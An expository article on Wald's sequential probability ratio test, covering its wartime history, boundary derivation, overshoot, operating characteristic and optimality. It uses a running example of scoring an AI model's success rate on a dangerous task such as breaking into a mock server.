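# Wald's sequential probability ratio test and the accumulation of evidence that an AI system is dangerous

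## What problem does a sequential test solve?

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised it in 1943 for testing American munitions. Older tests fix the number of observations in advance, but in Wald's the tester weighs each observation as it arrives and stops once the accumulated evidence for either hypothesis is strong enough.

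People who evaluate AI systems face a similar problem. A developer may test a model for a dangerous ability at successive checkpoints (versions saved during training), then again before and after release. Evidence builds up with each attempt, each attempt takes time and money, and the developer wants to learn early if the model is dangerous. Whether the developer can use Wald's test for these evaluations depends on the test's assumptions, which a small example makes easier to see.

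Suppose evaluators give a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a mock server, and score each attempt as a success or a failure. Each scored attempt is one observation, or trial. Under the safe hypothesis the model succeeds in 2% of trials, and under the danger hypothesis it succeeds in 10%. We assume these figures for the example. A real evaluator would have to justify them, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time fits neither hypothesis. The example also assumes that the success rate stays constant and that trials are independent, so the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the next.

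The false-alarm rate, alpha, is the probability that an evaluator declares a safe system dangerous, and the miss rate, beta, is the probability that the evaluator declares a dangerous system safe. The example allows a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 1%, on the assumption that releasing a dangerous system is worse than holding back a safe one.

The evidence itself goes into a single number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the data are under the danger hypothesis than under the safe one. A success has probability 0.10 under the first and 0.02 under the second, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. A failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes the ratio is

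$$\Lambda = 5^{k} \times 0.918^{\,n-k}.$$

Three successes in the first twenty trials give a likelihood ratio of about 29. A success is rare under both hypotheses but much rarer under the safe one, and it takes about 19 failures to offset one success.

Multiplying the factors in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are statistically independent given each hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good stated this condition in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a paper that the US National Security Agency later released. Most of the difficulty in applying the test to AI systems comes from this condition.

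### One look at a fixed number of trials

The standard way to test the two hypotheses is to choose a number of trials, run them all, count the successes and declare danger if the count reaches a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a fixed number of trials, a test that declares danger when the likelihood ratio is above a cutoff has the lowest miss rate of all tests with the same false-alarm rate.

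Each outcome the evaluator adds to the "danger" list raises the false-alarm rate by that outcome's probability under the safe hypothesis. It also raises the chance of catching a dangerous model by the outcome's probability under the danger hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first. To catch as many dangerous models as possible within a fixed false-alarm limit, the evaluator should therefore add the outcomes with the highest ratios first and stop when the limit is reached. In the example, the ratio rises with every extra success, so a cutoff on the ratio is the same as a threshold on the number of successes.

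By exact binomial calculation, the smallest number of trials that keeps both error rates within their limits is 127, with danger declared at 6 or more successes. A safe model then reaches the threshold 4.3% of the time, and a dangerous one falls short of it 0.997% of the time. With 126 trials and the same threshold, the miss rate is 1.07%, which is just too high. A threshold of 5 cannot meet both limits, because keeping false alarms under 5% would allow at most 99 trials, and a dangerous model would then be missed 2.5% of the time.

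At the threshold of six successes in 127 trials, the likelihood ratio is about 0.52. The data are nearly twice as probable under the safe hypothesis, yet the evaluator declares the model dangerous. This happens because missing only 1% of dangerous models requires flagging some results that slightly favor the safe hypothesis.

The false-alarm rate also differs from the probability that a flagged model is safe. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, then out of 10,000 tested models the procedure flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 426 of the 9,900 safe ones, so fewer than one flagged model in five is dangerous. Turning a likelihood ratio into a probability requires starting odds, which are multiplied by the ratio. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 that the model was dangerous, and then saw the three successes in twenty trials, should move to odds of a bit over 3 to 1.

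A fixed sample also wastes trials. In the example, a dangerous model reaches its sixth success at around the 60th trial on average, and no later failures can change the verdict. The evaluator can stop there without affecting either error rate. This kind of early stopping saves at most five of the 127 trials when the verdict is safe, because a sixth success remains possible until the evaluator has seen 122 failures.

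### What repeated looks do to the false-alarm rate

A more tempting shortcut is to check after each trial whether the result so far is statistically significant, and to stop if it is. A result is significant at the 5% level if a safe model would produce at least that many successes no more than 5% of the time. In the example, this means declaring the model dangerous after a first success by trial 2, a second by trial 18, a third by trial 41, a fourth by trial 69, a fifth by trial 99 or a sixth by trial 127.

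Each of these checks, taken alone, has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But the safe model has 127 chances to trigger a false alarm, and the evaluator acts on the first one. The exact probability that it triggers at least one is 14.6%, compared with 4.3% for a single check at the end. Nearly four percentage points of the 14.6% come from the first two trials, where one lucky success is enough to trigger an alarm.

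(The miss rate can only fall under this rule, because any model with six successes at trial 127 has tripped a check by then. An evaluator who cares about nothing except misses might not mind. But then the honest course is to state a false-alarm rate of 15%, and at that rate there are cheaper designs.)

Statisticians worked out the general pattern in the context of medical trials, where doctors want to stop once one treatment is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often a researcher who tests after every observation will find a "significant" result when there is nothing to find. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for a nominal level of 5%:

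| Number of looks | False-positive rate, normally distributed data | False-positive rate, yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The yes-or-no column is for a fair coin and a researcher looking for bias in either direction. Its rates start low because no result in the first five tosses can be significant, since even five heads in a row happen too often by chance, so only later looks can produce a false positive. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) re-ran the coin case with 10,000 simulated experiments for each entry and got much the same numbers, with a rate of about 26% at 150 looks. The 14.6% in the running example is lower than the coin's rate at a similar number of looks, partly because the evaluator watches for only one kind of deviation.

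Taking fewer looks at the data raises the false-positive rate less, but the increase can still be considerable. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) found that five unadjusted looks at the 5% level produced an actual false-positive rate of about 14% in simulated cancer trials. A developer might realistically stop to evaluate a model at five checkpoints.

The false positive rate grows more slowly with each additional look because successive looks share most of their data. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time, whereas ten looks at one growing data set give 19%. But random fluctuations in the running total will eventually carry it past any fixed significance level, so an evaluator who kept testing a perfectly safe model this way, with no limit on the number of trials, would declare it dangerous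 with probability one.

One repair is to use a stricter significance level at each look. For ten looks, the biostatistics text *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a level of 1.06% per look, which brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. Klim McPherson had published almost the same number, 1.07%, in 1974, and according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also insisted that researchers write the number and timing of their looks into the protocol beforehand. A stricter level makes real effects easier to miss, and Skovlund puts the increase in maximum sample size needed to compensate at 10 to 20% for up to five looks. Other schedules require very strong evidence early on and less towards the end, which avoids most of that increase but makes a very early stop unlikely.

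All of these methods take a test designed for a single look and make it stricter to allow for extra ones. The question that reached Wald was roughly whether one could instead design a test for continuous looking from the start.

### Columbia, Bletchley Park and a restricted report

During the Second World War, W. Allen Wallis was director of research at the Statistical Research Group, which the US government supported at Columbia University. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes at length from his 1980 memoir on the origin of sequential analysis. Testing a new piece of ordnance could take thousands of rounds. An officer remarked to Wallis that a "wise and experienced" observer would often see within a few hundred or a few thousand rounds that the new design was far better or far worse than hoped. This raised the question of whether a mechanical rule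 could determine when to stop early.

Wallis took the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who joined the group in 1943. Friedman recalled, in an account reprinted in the lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, that the Navy was comparing two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs. The two men saw that a test somewhat inferior at any given sample size might still be better overall if it had a good chance of ending early. They also suspected that the mathematics was beyond them, or at least beyond Wallis, and they handed the idea over even though they thought they would probably lose most of the credit.

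Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected sequential tests, if they existed, to be less powerful than existing tests. A day later he called again to say that such tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them. This account comes from Wallis, who wrote it decades later, drawing partly on a 1950 letter. Wallis had a share in the idea, but he credits Wald with the whole solution, which makes it less likely that he distorted the story in his own favour.

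Wald set out the theory in a report to the government's Applied Mathematics Panel in September 1943. The authorities restricted its circulation because, as Ludbrook explains, the method was an economical and sensitive way to test munitions. An army that can accept or reject a batch of shells after fewer firings saves shells and time. The first open publication was *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), and a US government catalogue lists the official reprint with the note "No longer restricted". Wald's book *Sequential Analysis* followed in 1947.

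Others had reached similar ideas, also in secret. In Britain the statistician George Barnard led a group working on when to stop sampling. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing had developed such a method by 1940 or 1941 while attacking the German naval Enigma cipher. Good, who had been Turing's main statistical assistant, describes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) how the codebreakers scored evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that independent pieces of evidence added up instead of multiplying. They entered the scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, and so called the procedure Banburismus and the unit the ban. Good thought that the smallest change in evidence a person can feel was about a deciban (a tenth of a ban) or half a deciban.

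In the running example, a success adds about 7 decibans of evidence that the model is dangerous, and a failure adds about 0.37 decibans of evidence that it is safe. On Good's estimate, an evaluator would not notice the evidence from a single failure, but about nineteen failures cancel a success, which is a fair argument for keeping a written tally.

Turing already had part of Wald's test. In 1998 Good, who was not a neutral source, called Banburismus "the first example of sequential analysis, at least the first notable example", according to Virginia Tech's library blog. According to Good's paper on the Bayes-Turing factors, Turing had proposed accepting a hypothesis when the running score reached one threshold and rejecting it when the score fell below another, and he could estimate in advance how many trials this would take. He did not, according to Good, work out the theory of how the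 score moves between the two thresholds. Wald, who came to the method independently, developed that theory much further, and an evaluator needs it to place the thresholds so that false alarms stay at 5% and misses at 1%.

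## How does Wald's test decide when to stop?

After every trial, an evaluator who uses Wald's test can declare the model dangerous, declare it safe, or run another trial. The choice depends only on where the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_n$ stands after $n$ trials. Before the first trial the evaluator fixes an upper boundary $A$, above 1, and a lower boundary $B$, below 1. Then:

- if $\Lambda_n \ge A$, stop and declare danger;
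- if $\Lambda_n \le B$, stop and declare safety;
- if $B < \Lambda_n < A$, run another trial.

The values between the boundaries form the continuation region. The ratio starts at 1 because no data yet favor either hypothesis, and each result multiplies it by 5 or by 0.918.

It is easier to work with logarithms, as Turing's codebreakers did. In natural logarithms a success adds 1.61 to the running sum and a failure subtracts 0.085. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials the sum is

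$$S_n = 1.61\,k - 0.085\,(n-k),$$

and the evaluator stops when it reaches $\ln A$ from below or $\ln B$ from above.

### Where the boundaries come from

Wald's boundaries follow from a short argument about which sequences of results end in which verdict. Take any sequence that ends in a declaration of danger. The ratio was at least $A$ when the evaluator stopped, so that sequence is at least $A$ times as probable if the model is dangerous as it is if the model is safe. The same is true of every other sequence that ends this way, and therefore of all of them added together. Their total probability is $1-\beta$ for a dangerous model, because such a model gets the right verdict unless the evaluator misses it. For a safe model it is $\alpha$. So

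$$1-\beta \;\ge\; A\,\alpha, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A \le \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Sequences that end in a declaration of safety are at most $B$ times as probable under danger as under safety. Their total probabilities are $\beta$ and $1-\alpha$, so

$$\beta \;\le\; B\,(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

(Both steps assume that the test always ends, so that a dangerous model which escapes one verdict must get the other. The reason it does comes below.)

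If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, "at least" and "at most" would become "exactly", and both inequalities would be equations. Wald proposed treating them as equations anyway. In the running example,

$$A = \frac{0.99}{0.05} = 19.8, \qquad B = \frac{0.01}{0.95} = 0.0105,$$

with logarithms 2.99 and −4.55. Roughly speaking, the evaluator declares danger on results that a dangerous model produces about 20 times as often as a safe one. The false-alarm rate does most of the work in setting $A$, and the miss rate does most of the work in setting $B$. Halving alpha doubles $A$ and barely moves $B$.

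### Overshoot, and the error rates an evaluator really gets

The ratio does not land exactly on the boundaries. Two successes in the first two trials take it from 1 to 5 to 25, past the boundary at 19.8. The amount by which the last observation carries the ratio past a boundary is called the overshoot. Because of it, the evaluator usually stops with more evidence than the boundary requires, so errors tend to be rarer than planned.

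Wald's inequalities still limit the damage in the other direction. Write $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ for the true error rates of a test that uses the approximate boundaries. The argument above, applied to this test, gives $\alpha'/(1-\beta') \le \alpha/(1-\beta)$ and $\beta'/(1-\alpha') \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$. Since $1-\beta'$ and $1-\alpha'$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\alpha' \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta' \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

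In the example, the false-alarm rate is at most 5.05% and the miss rate at most 1.05%. Multiplying out the two earlier inequalities and adding them gives $\alpha' + \beta' \le \alpha + \beta$. The two error rates therefore sum to at most 6%, so at most one of them can exceed its target.

How far the error rates fall below target depends on the size of a single step. MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) show that if one observation can multiply the ratio by at most $K$, the ratio at a danger verdict is less than $KA$. Here $K$ is 5, so the ratio at a danger verdict is below 99, and the false-alarm rate cannot be less than about 1%. A failure changes the ratio by only 8%, so the miss rate is between 0.92% and 1.05%.

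Causey (1985), in *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, describes how to calculate the exact error rates for success-or-failure data. After each trial, the method updates the probability of each possible number of successes among runs that have not yet stopped, and adds up the probability that crosses each boundary. For the running example, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.9% and a miss rate of about 0.97%. The upper boundary, which large steps cross, is much stricter than it needs to be, and the lower one is nearly exact.

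Other worked examples show the same pattern. *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests* (Lehmann, 2012) gives exact figures for a test of 5% against 17%. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes how engineers check a system by running it many times and scoring each run, which is close to what an AI evaluator does. It reports simulated error rates for one such test. The lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* simulates a test of two hypotheses so far apart that it needs fewer than two observations on average.

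| Test | Error rates aimed for | Error rates obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% against 10% (running example) | 5% and 1% | 2.9% and 0.97% |
| 5% against 17% (Lehmann) | 5% and 10% | 3.1% and 9.9% |
| 1% against 7% (Causey) | 5% and 5% | 2.8% and 4.9% |
| 50% against 30% (Legay and Delahaye) | 20% and 10% | 17.5% and 8.2% |
| Two well-separated distributions (the Friedman lecture) | 5% and 10% | 1.2% and 2.2% |

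The gap is widest in the last row, where a single observation can carry the ratio far past a boundary. Wald discussed the approximation in a passage of his 1947 book that the Friedman lecture reprints. He argued that it does not appreciably reduce the tester's protection against wrong decisions, and that its only drawback is a possible increase in the number of observations.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the approximate boundaries do not guarantee either error rate separately, and that widely used software applies them anyway. An evaluator who needs a guarantee can use $A = 1/\alpha$ and $B = \beta$ instead. Neither error rate can then exceed its target, because $\alpha' \le (1-\beta')/A$ and $\beta' \le (1-\alpha')B$.

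In the running example, this guarantee changes little. The boundaries become 20 and 0.01, the test stops after 55 failures with no success instead of 54, and the conditions for declaring danger stay the same until the ninth success. Causey instead adjusts the target rates he enters into the formula until the true rates come out right. In his example, entering a false-alarm rate of 10.5% produced a true rate of 5.0%. This is legitimate when the evaluator can compute the exact rates, but reckless otherwise.

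### One run, trial by trial

Suppose a model fails its first eleven attempts. Each failure lowers the sum by 0.085, so after the eleventh it is −0.94. The twelfth attempt succeeds and raises the sum to 0.67, which slightly favors the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. The model then fails twenty-eight times in a row. The table shows the sum just before and just after each success.

| Trial | Successes so far | Sum before this trial | Sum after it |
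|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.94 | 0.67 |
| 41 | 2 | −1.71 | −0.10 |
| 55 | 3 | −1.21 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| 71 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.43 |
| 79 | 6 | 1.83 | 3.44 |

At trial 79 the sum passes 2.99 and the evaluator declares the model dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then about 31, which overshoots the boundary of 19.8. For most of the first 59 trials the evidence favoured safety, but the sum never came near −4.55.

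The evaluator needs at least 54 trials to declare a model safe if it never succeeds, and at least 74 if it succeeds once, because each success takes about 19 failures to cancel. If the model had stopped succeeding after trial 71, with five successes, the evaluator would have had to continue to trial 153 before declaring it safe.

The test can reach a danger verdict much sooner. Two successes are enough if the second comes by trial 4. After that, the evaluator needs a third success by trial 24, a fourth by 44, a fifth by 64 or a sixth by 84. These deadlines are all much earlier than those of the naive rule that stops at the first "significant" result, so Wald's test raises far fewer false alarms.

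### Two parallel lines

These deadlines are about 20 trials apart because the boundaries are straight lines on a plot of successes against trials. Setting the sum equal to $\ln A$ and $\ln B$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = 1.76 + 0.0503\,n \quad\text{(danger)}, \qquad k = -2.69 + 0.0503\,n \quad\text{(safety)}.$$

The evaluator plots a path that moves one step right with each trial and one step up with each success. Testing continues while the path stays between the two lines. The order of the results affects when the path first touches a line, but the evidence at any point depends only on the numbers of trials and successes so far.

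Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, use this fact to picture any testing rule as a coloring of a grid. Each cell stands for a pair of counts, and its color means "stop and choose the first hypothesis", "stop and choose the second" or "continue". In Wald's test, the "continue" cells form a straight diagonal band.

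The slope, 0.0503, depends only on the two hypothesized success rates. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* lists the same slope for 2% against 10% with a miss rate of 10%. The error rates change only the height of the lines. At a 10% miss rate the lower line is closer to the origin, and 27 failures in a row would be enough to declare a model safe. Lowering the miss rate from 10% to 1% doubles the minimum number of attempts needed to declare a model safe.

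### Why the test always ends

The rule has no maximum number of trials, but under Wald's assumptions the probability that a path stays between the lines forever is zero.

The continuation region is 7.54 wide on the logarithmic scale. Eighty-nine failures in a row lower the sum by slightly more than that, so they end the test from any point between the boundaries. A safe model produces 89 failures in a row about 17% of the time. If the trials are divided into blocks of 89, at most 83% of tests are still running after one block and at most 70% after two, and the share keeps falling towards zero. For a dangerous model, the same argument works with five successes in a row, which raise the sum by 8.05. Their probability is only 1 in 100,000 in any given five trials, but that is enough because the number of trials is unlimited. The proof in the MIT notes uses blocks in the same way. It requires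 each block to have the same chance of ending the test whatever happened earlier, so it assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed.

These limits are very loose, because the sum also drifts and this usually ends the test much sooner. On average, the sum falls by about 0.05 per trial for a safe model and rises by about 0.08 for a dangerous one. When Causey tuned his test of 1% against 7% to have true error rates of 5%, fewer than one run in 100,000 was still undecided after 369 trials.

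An evaluator with a fixed budget may have to stop a long run before the test reaches a verdict. Causey declares the rate low if his test reaches its cap. For dangerous capabilities this would be the wrong default, since it would clear a system when the evidence is inconclusive. Whichever verdict the evaluator assigns to undecided runs, the error rates change by no more than the probability of reaching the cap, so a generous cap changes them little.

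### A model between the two hypotheses

So far we have assumed that the model succeeds either 2% or 10% of the time. A real model could have any success rate, so the evaluator needs the test's operating characteristic, which is the probability of each verdict as a function of the true rate.

The derivation reuses the argument for the boundaries. For a true rate $p$, find the exponent $h$, other than zero, that satisfies

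$$p \cdot 5^{h} + (1-p)\cdot 0.918^{h} = 1.$$

The likelihood ratio raised to the power $h$ is then itself a likelihood ratio, between $p$ and some other success rate. The earlier argument applies to it with boundaries $A^h$ and $B^h$, and solving the two equations gives

$$P(\text{danger verdict}) \approx \frac{1-B^{h}}{A^{h}-B^{h}}.$$

If the true rate is 2%, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives 5%, the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 10%, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives 99%.

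| True success rate | Approximate probability of a danger verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.65% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 3.3% | 21% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 7.3% | 92% |
| 10% | 99% |

The 5% row is very close to the case where the sum has no drift. At a success rate of 5.03%, the slope of the two lines, successes and failures balance exactly, and the sum behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The chance of reaching the upper limit first is then the distance to the lower limit divided by the total distance between the limits, which is 4.55/7.54, or 60%. (The formula itself can't be used at this point because $h$ is zero, but its values on either side approach 60%.) The danger boundary is nearer because the evaluator chose to tolerate more false alarms than misses.

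Overshoot distorts these figures too. By exact calculation, the evaluator declares a model with a 5% success rate dangerous about 56% of the time. Lehmann reports a similar shift in his test of 5% against 17%. For a true rate of 9.9%, the approximation gives 44% and the exact value is 41%.

The probability of a danger verdict never falls as the model's true success rate rises. Lehmann proves this by comparing two models given the same sequence of random draws. The model with the higher success rate succeeds whenever the other does, and sometimes when it does not, so its path is never lower and it crosses the upper line whenever the other path does. A model that succeeds less than 2% of the time therefore causes no more false alarms than one at 2%, and the evaluator misses a model above 10% no more often than one at 10%.

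The test gives no such protection between those rates. Legay and Delahaye call this gap the indifference region because the tester is assumed not to care which verdict comes out there, but an AI evaluator might care a great deal. Suppose a 5% success rate at breaking into servers is unacceptable. An evaluator who sets the danger hypothesis at 10% will clear a model with that 5% rate more than four times in ten, and adjusting alpha and beta while keeping the same two hypotheses does not fix this very well. The evaluator has to lower the danger hypothesis to 5%, which makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart and the test longer.

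### Prior odds and the costs of mistakes

The formulas for $A$ and $B$ contain only alpha and beta, so the choice of those two numbers has to reflect the evaluator's prior belief that the model is dangerous and the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The quality-control text *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual advice for factory inspection, which is to choose a smaller beta if letting bad items through is costly and a smaller alpha if rejecting good batches is costly.

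Lehmann makes the connection precise. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_d$ be the prior probabilities that the model is safe and dangerous, $w_\alpha$ and $w_\beta$ the costs of a false alarm and a miss, $c$ the cost of one trial, and $E_s(N)$ and $E_d(N)$ the expected sample sizes for a safe and a dangerous model. The average total cost is

$$\pi_s\,[\,w_\alpha\,\alpha + c\,E_s(N)\,] + \pi_d\,[\,w_\beta\,\beta + c\,E_d(N)\,].$$

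If testing is worthwhile at all, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to keep testing while the updated probability of danger lies between two limits. These limits depend on the costs of trials and errors and on the two hypotheses, but not on the prior. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the two verdicts are equally good when the probability of danger is about 2%, so the limits lie on either side of that figure. The limits move towards 0 and 1 as trials become cheaper, and towards each other as trials become more expensive, until it is best to decide without testing.

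$A$ and $B$ are the probability limits, expressed as odds, divided by the prior odds of danger. An evaluator who starts at odds of 1 to 9 and uses $A = 19.8$ and $B = 0.0105$ in effect declares danger when its probability reaches about 69%, and safety only when that probability falls to roughly 1 in 860.

Now suppose the evaluator thinks that only one model in a hundred is dangerous. To keep the old limits on the updated probability, the evaluator has to multiply both boundaries by 11, to about 218 and 0.116. These boundaries correspond to a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 11.5%, and 26 straight failures would now clear a model.

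The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the prior probability that the model is dangerous, which nobody can measure well. A developer who wants to release a model has a strong incentive to believe that dangerous models are rare, and this belief alone would halve the testing needed for a clean result. The error rates alpha and beta don't depend on the prior, so an outside party can set and check them without first estimating how likely the model is to be dangerous.

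## In what sense is the test optimal, and how much sampling does it save?

Because the length of Wald's test is random, the natural measure of its cost is the expected sample size, the average number of trials before it stops. Write $N$ for the number of trials in a run and $S_N$ for the running sum of log-likelihood ratios at the moment of stopping. The expected sample size follows from an identity known as Wald's equation:

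$$E(S_N) = E(N)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in the sum per trial. For a fixed number of trials this would be obvious. For a random number it needs an argument, because the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the same results that make up the sum.

MIT's notes give the proof. The $j$-th trial contributes to the sum only if the test is still running after $j-1$ trials. This depends only on the earlier results, so it is independent of the $j$-th result. The average contribution of the $j$-th trial is therefore $\mu$ times the probability that the test gets that far, and adding these probabilities over all $j$ gives the expected sample size. The equation also requires the expected sample size to be finite, which it is here because the chance of a run longer than $n$ trials shrinks at least geometrically as $n$ grows.

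Suppose for the moment that the sum ends exactly on a boundary. A safe model ends at 2.99 with probability 5% and at −4.55 with probability 95%, and its sum falls by 0.0513 per trial. For a dangerous model the probabilities are 99% and 1%, and the sum rises by 0.0843 per trial. So

$$E_s(N) \approx \frac{0.05(2.99) + 0.95(-4.55)}{-0.0513} \approx 81, \qquad E_d(N) \approx \frac{0.99(2.99) + 0.01(-4.55)}{0.0843} \approx 35.$$

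The fixed-sample test needed 127 trials in either case.

Both figures are too low because the sum overshoots the thresholds. The exact averages, computed with Causey's trial-by-trial method, are about 85 trials for a safe model and 42 for a dangerous one. The correction is larger for a dangerous model because its runs usually end on a success, which overshoots by more than a failure does. When the evaluator declares danger, the sum averages about 3.6, compared with a threshold of 2.99. An evaluator who budgets 35 trials per dangerous model would need about a fifth more on average.

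### Comparing like with like

The saving depends on the fixed test used for comparison. Compared with a fixed test of 127 trials, Wald's test saves about a third of the trials for a safe model and two thirds for a dangerous one. But an evaluator running the fixed test could stop at the sixth success, which comes at around trial 60 for a dangerous model. Compared with this more sensible procedure, Wald's test saves about 30% of the trials for a dangerous model.

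Wald's test has true error rates of 2.9% and 0.97%. A fixed test as strict as that needs 142 trials, with danger declared at seven successes.

The test saves less sampling when the model is safe, because the lower boundary is further from the start than the upper one and the sum drifts more slowly. Clearing a safe model therefore takes more samples on average than flagging a dangerous one, and most models an evaluator tests will presumably be safe.

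Wald's equation also gives a lower bound on the expected sample size of any test with error rates exactly $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whatever its stopping rule, and so limits how much another test could improve on Wald's. Among a safe model's runs that end in a safety verdict, the average likelihood ratio must equal $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, because multiplying each run's probability by its ratio gives its probability under the danger hypothesis. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average sum of log-likelihood ratios on those runs is at most $\ln[\beta/(1-\alpha)]$. The same reasoning limits the average sum on runs that end in a danger verdict. Putting both limits into Wald's equation gives the lower bound.

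For error rates of 5% and 1%, the floors are the 81 and 35 trials above. For 2.9% and 0.97%, they are about 85 and 41. Wald's test averages 85 and 42, so no test with those error rates could average many fewer trials.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

The exact result is stronger, since it does not depend on how close the test comes to the floor. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, confirming Wald's earlier conjecture. Let $S_0$ be any SPRT and $S_1$ any other test of the same two hypotheses with a finite expected sample size. If the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of $S_1$ are both no higher than those of $S_0$, then the expected sample size of $S_1$ is at least as large as that of $S_0$, whichever hypothesis is true.

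The theorem shows that no test with the same error rates can be quicker on average on dangerous models, even if it is slower on safe ones. MIT's notes call this property "unexpectedly strong". An evaluator who wants quicker danger verdicts has to accept higher error rates.

The theorem's comparison is based on the SPRT's actual error rates, which can differ from the evaluator's targets. If the target false-alarm rate is 5% but the actual rate is lower, the theorem does not rule out a quicker test with an actual rate of 5%. Lowering the upper boundary until the actual rate rises to 5% gives such a test, which is also an SPRT.

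### Why the theorem is true

The theorem's statement includes no costs or prior probabilities, but the usual proofs introduce both and remove them at the end, as *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), a companion set of MIT notes, remarks. The costs and priors turn a problem with several competing aims (two error rates, two expected sample sizes) into one with a single number to minimize.

Let $c$, $w_\alpha$ and $w_\beta$ again be the losses from a trial, a false alarm and a miss, and let $\pi$ be the current probability that the model is dangerous. If the evaluator stops now and picks the verdict with the lower expected loss, that loss is the smaller of $\pi w_\beta$ and $(1-\pi)w_\alpha$. Plotted against $\pi$, it looks like a tent. It is zero at both ends, where the answer is certain, and highest where the two verdicts have equal expected loss.

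The alternative is to run at least one more trial and then proceed as well as possible. Any plan for doing so has one expected cost if the model is safe and another if it is dangerous, so its overall expected cost is a straight line in $\pi$. The lowest expected cost at each $\pi$ is the height of the lowest line there, so the curve of lowest costs can only bend downward. At $\pi = 0$ and $\pi = 1$ this curve is above the tent, because a further trial costs $c$ and gives the evaluator no information.

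At the left end, the edge is above the tent's straight left side. Because the edge bends only downward, once it drops below that side it can't rise back above it before the peak. The same holds from the right. The values of $\pi$ where another trial is worth running therefore form a single interval around the peak, or there are none and the evaluator should decide at once.

The same interval applies after every trial because money already spent can't be recovered, and expected future costs depend only on the current $\pi$, not on the number of trials so far. Converting the limits on $\pi$ to odds and dividing by the prior odds gives limits on the likelihood ratio, so the cheapest rule is an SPRT.

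It remains to remove the costs. Given any SPRT and any prior, one can choose $w_\alpha$, $w_\beta$ and $c$ so that this SPRT is the cheapest rule (this is the hard part of the proof). Consider a rival test whose error rates are no higher. Its expected bill for mistakes is no higher either, yet its total bill can't be lower, so it can't spend less on trials:

$$\pi_s E_s(N) + \pi_d E_d(N) \;\le\; \pi_s E_s(N') + \pi_d E_d(N'),$$

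where $N'$ is the rival's sample size and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_d$ are the priors, as before. This holds for every prior. Letting $\pi_s$ approach 1 gives the theorem's claim about safe models, and letting $\pi_d$ approach 1 gives the one about dangerous models.

Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, points out a gap in Wald and Wolfowitz's original proof. They needed to know that the rule they had built always ends. This follows easily if the rule is an SPRT, but their argument that it is an SPRT already relied on its being optimal. Skibinsky fills the gap and also drops the restriction to competing tests with a finite expected sample size.

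*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) extends the cost argument to a much more general setting, in which someone at each stage either takes one of several actions or collects more information at a cost. It characterizes the best policy under very general assumptions about the data and the sampling costs, and gives explicit solutions for the case relevant here, two actions with a constant cost per observation.

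Pabbaraju and colleagues give a more hands-on proof for the simplest case, a coin that lands heads with probability either $1/2+\varepsilon$ or $1/2-\varepsilon$. In this case, Wald's test with equal error rates is to toss the coin until heads or tails leads by some number $c$, then decide that the coin favors the leading side. The proof starts from an arbitrary rule, represented as a coloring of the grid of head and tail counts, and improves it a few cells at a time. Each rule is scored by the sum of its two error rates plus a constant times the sum of its two expected numbers of tosses, and a lower score is better.

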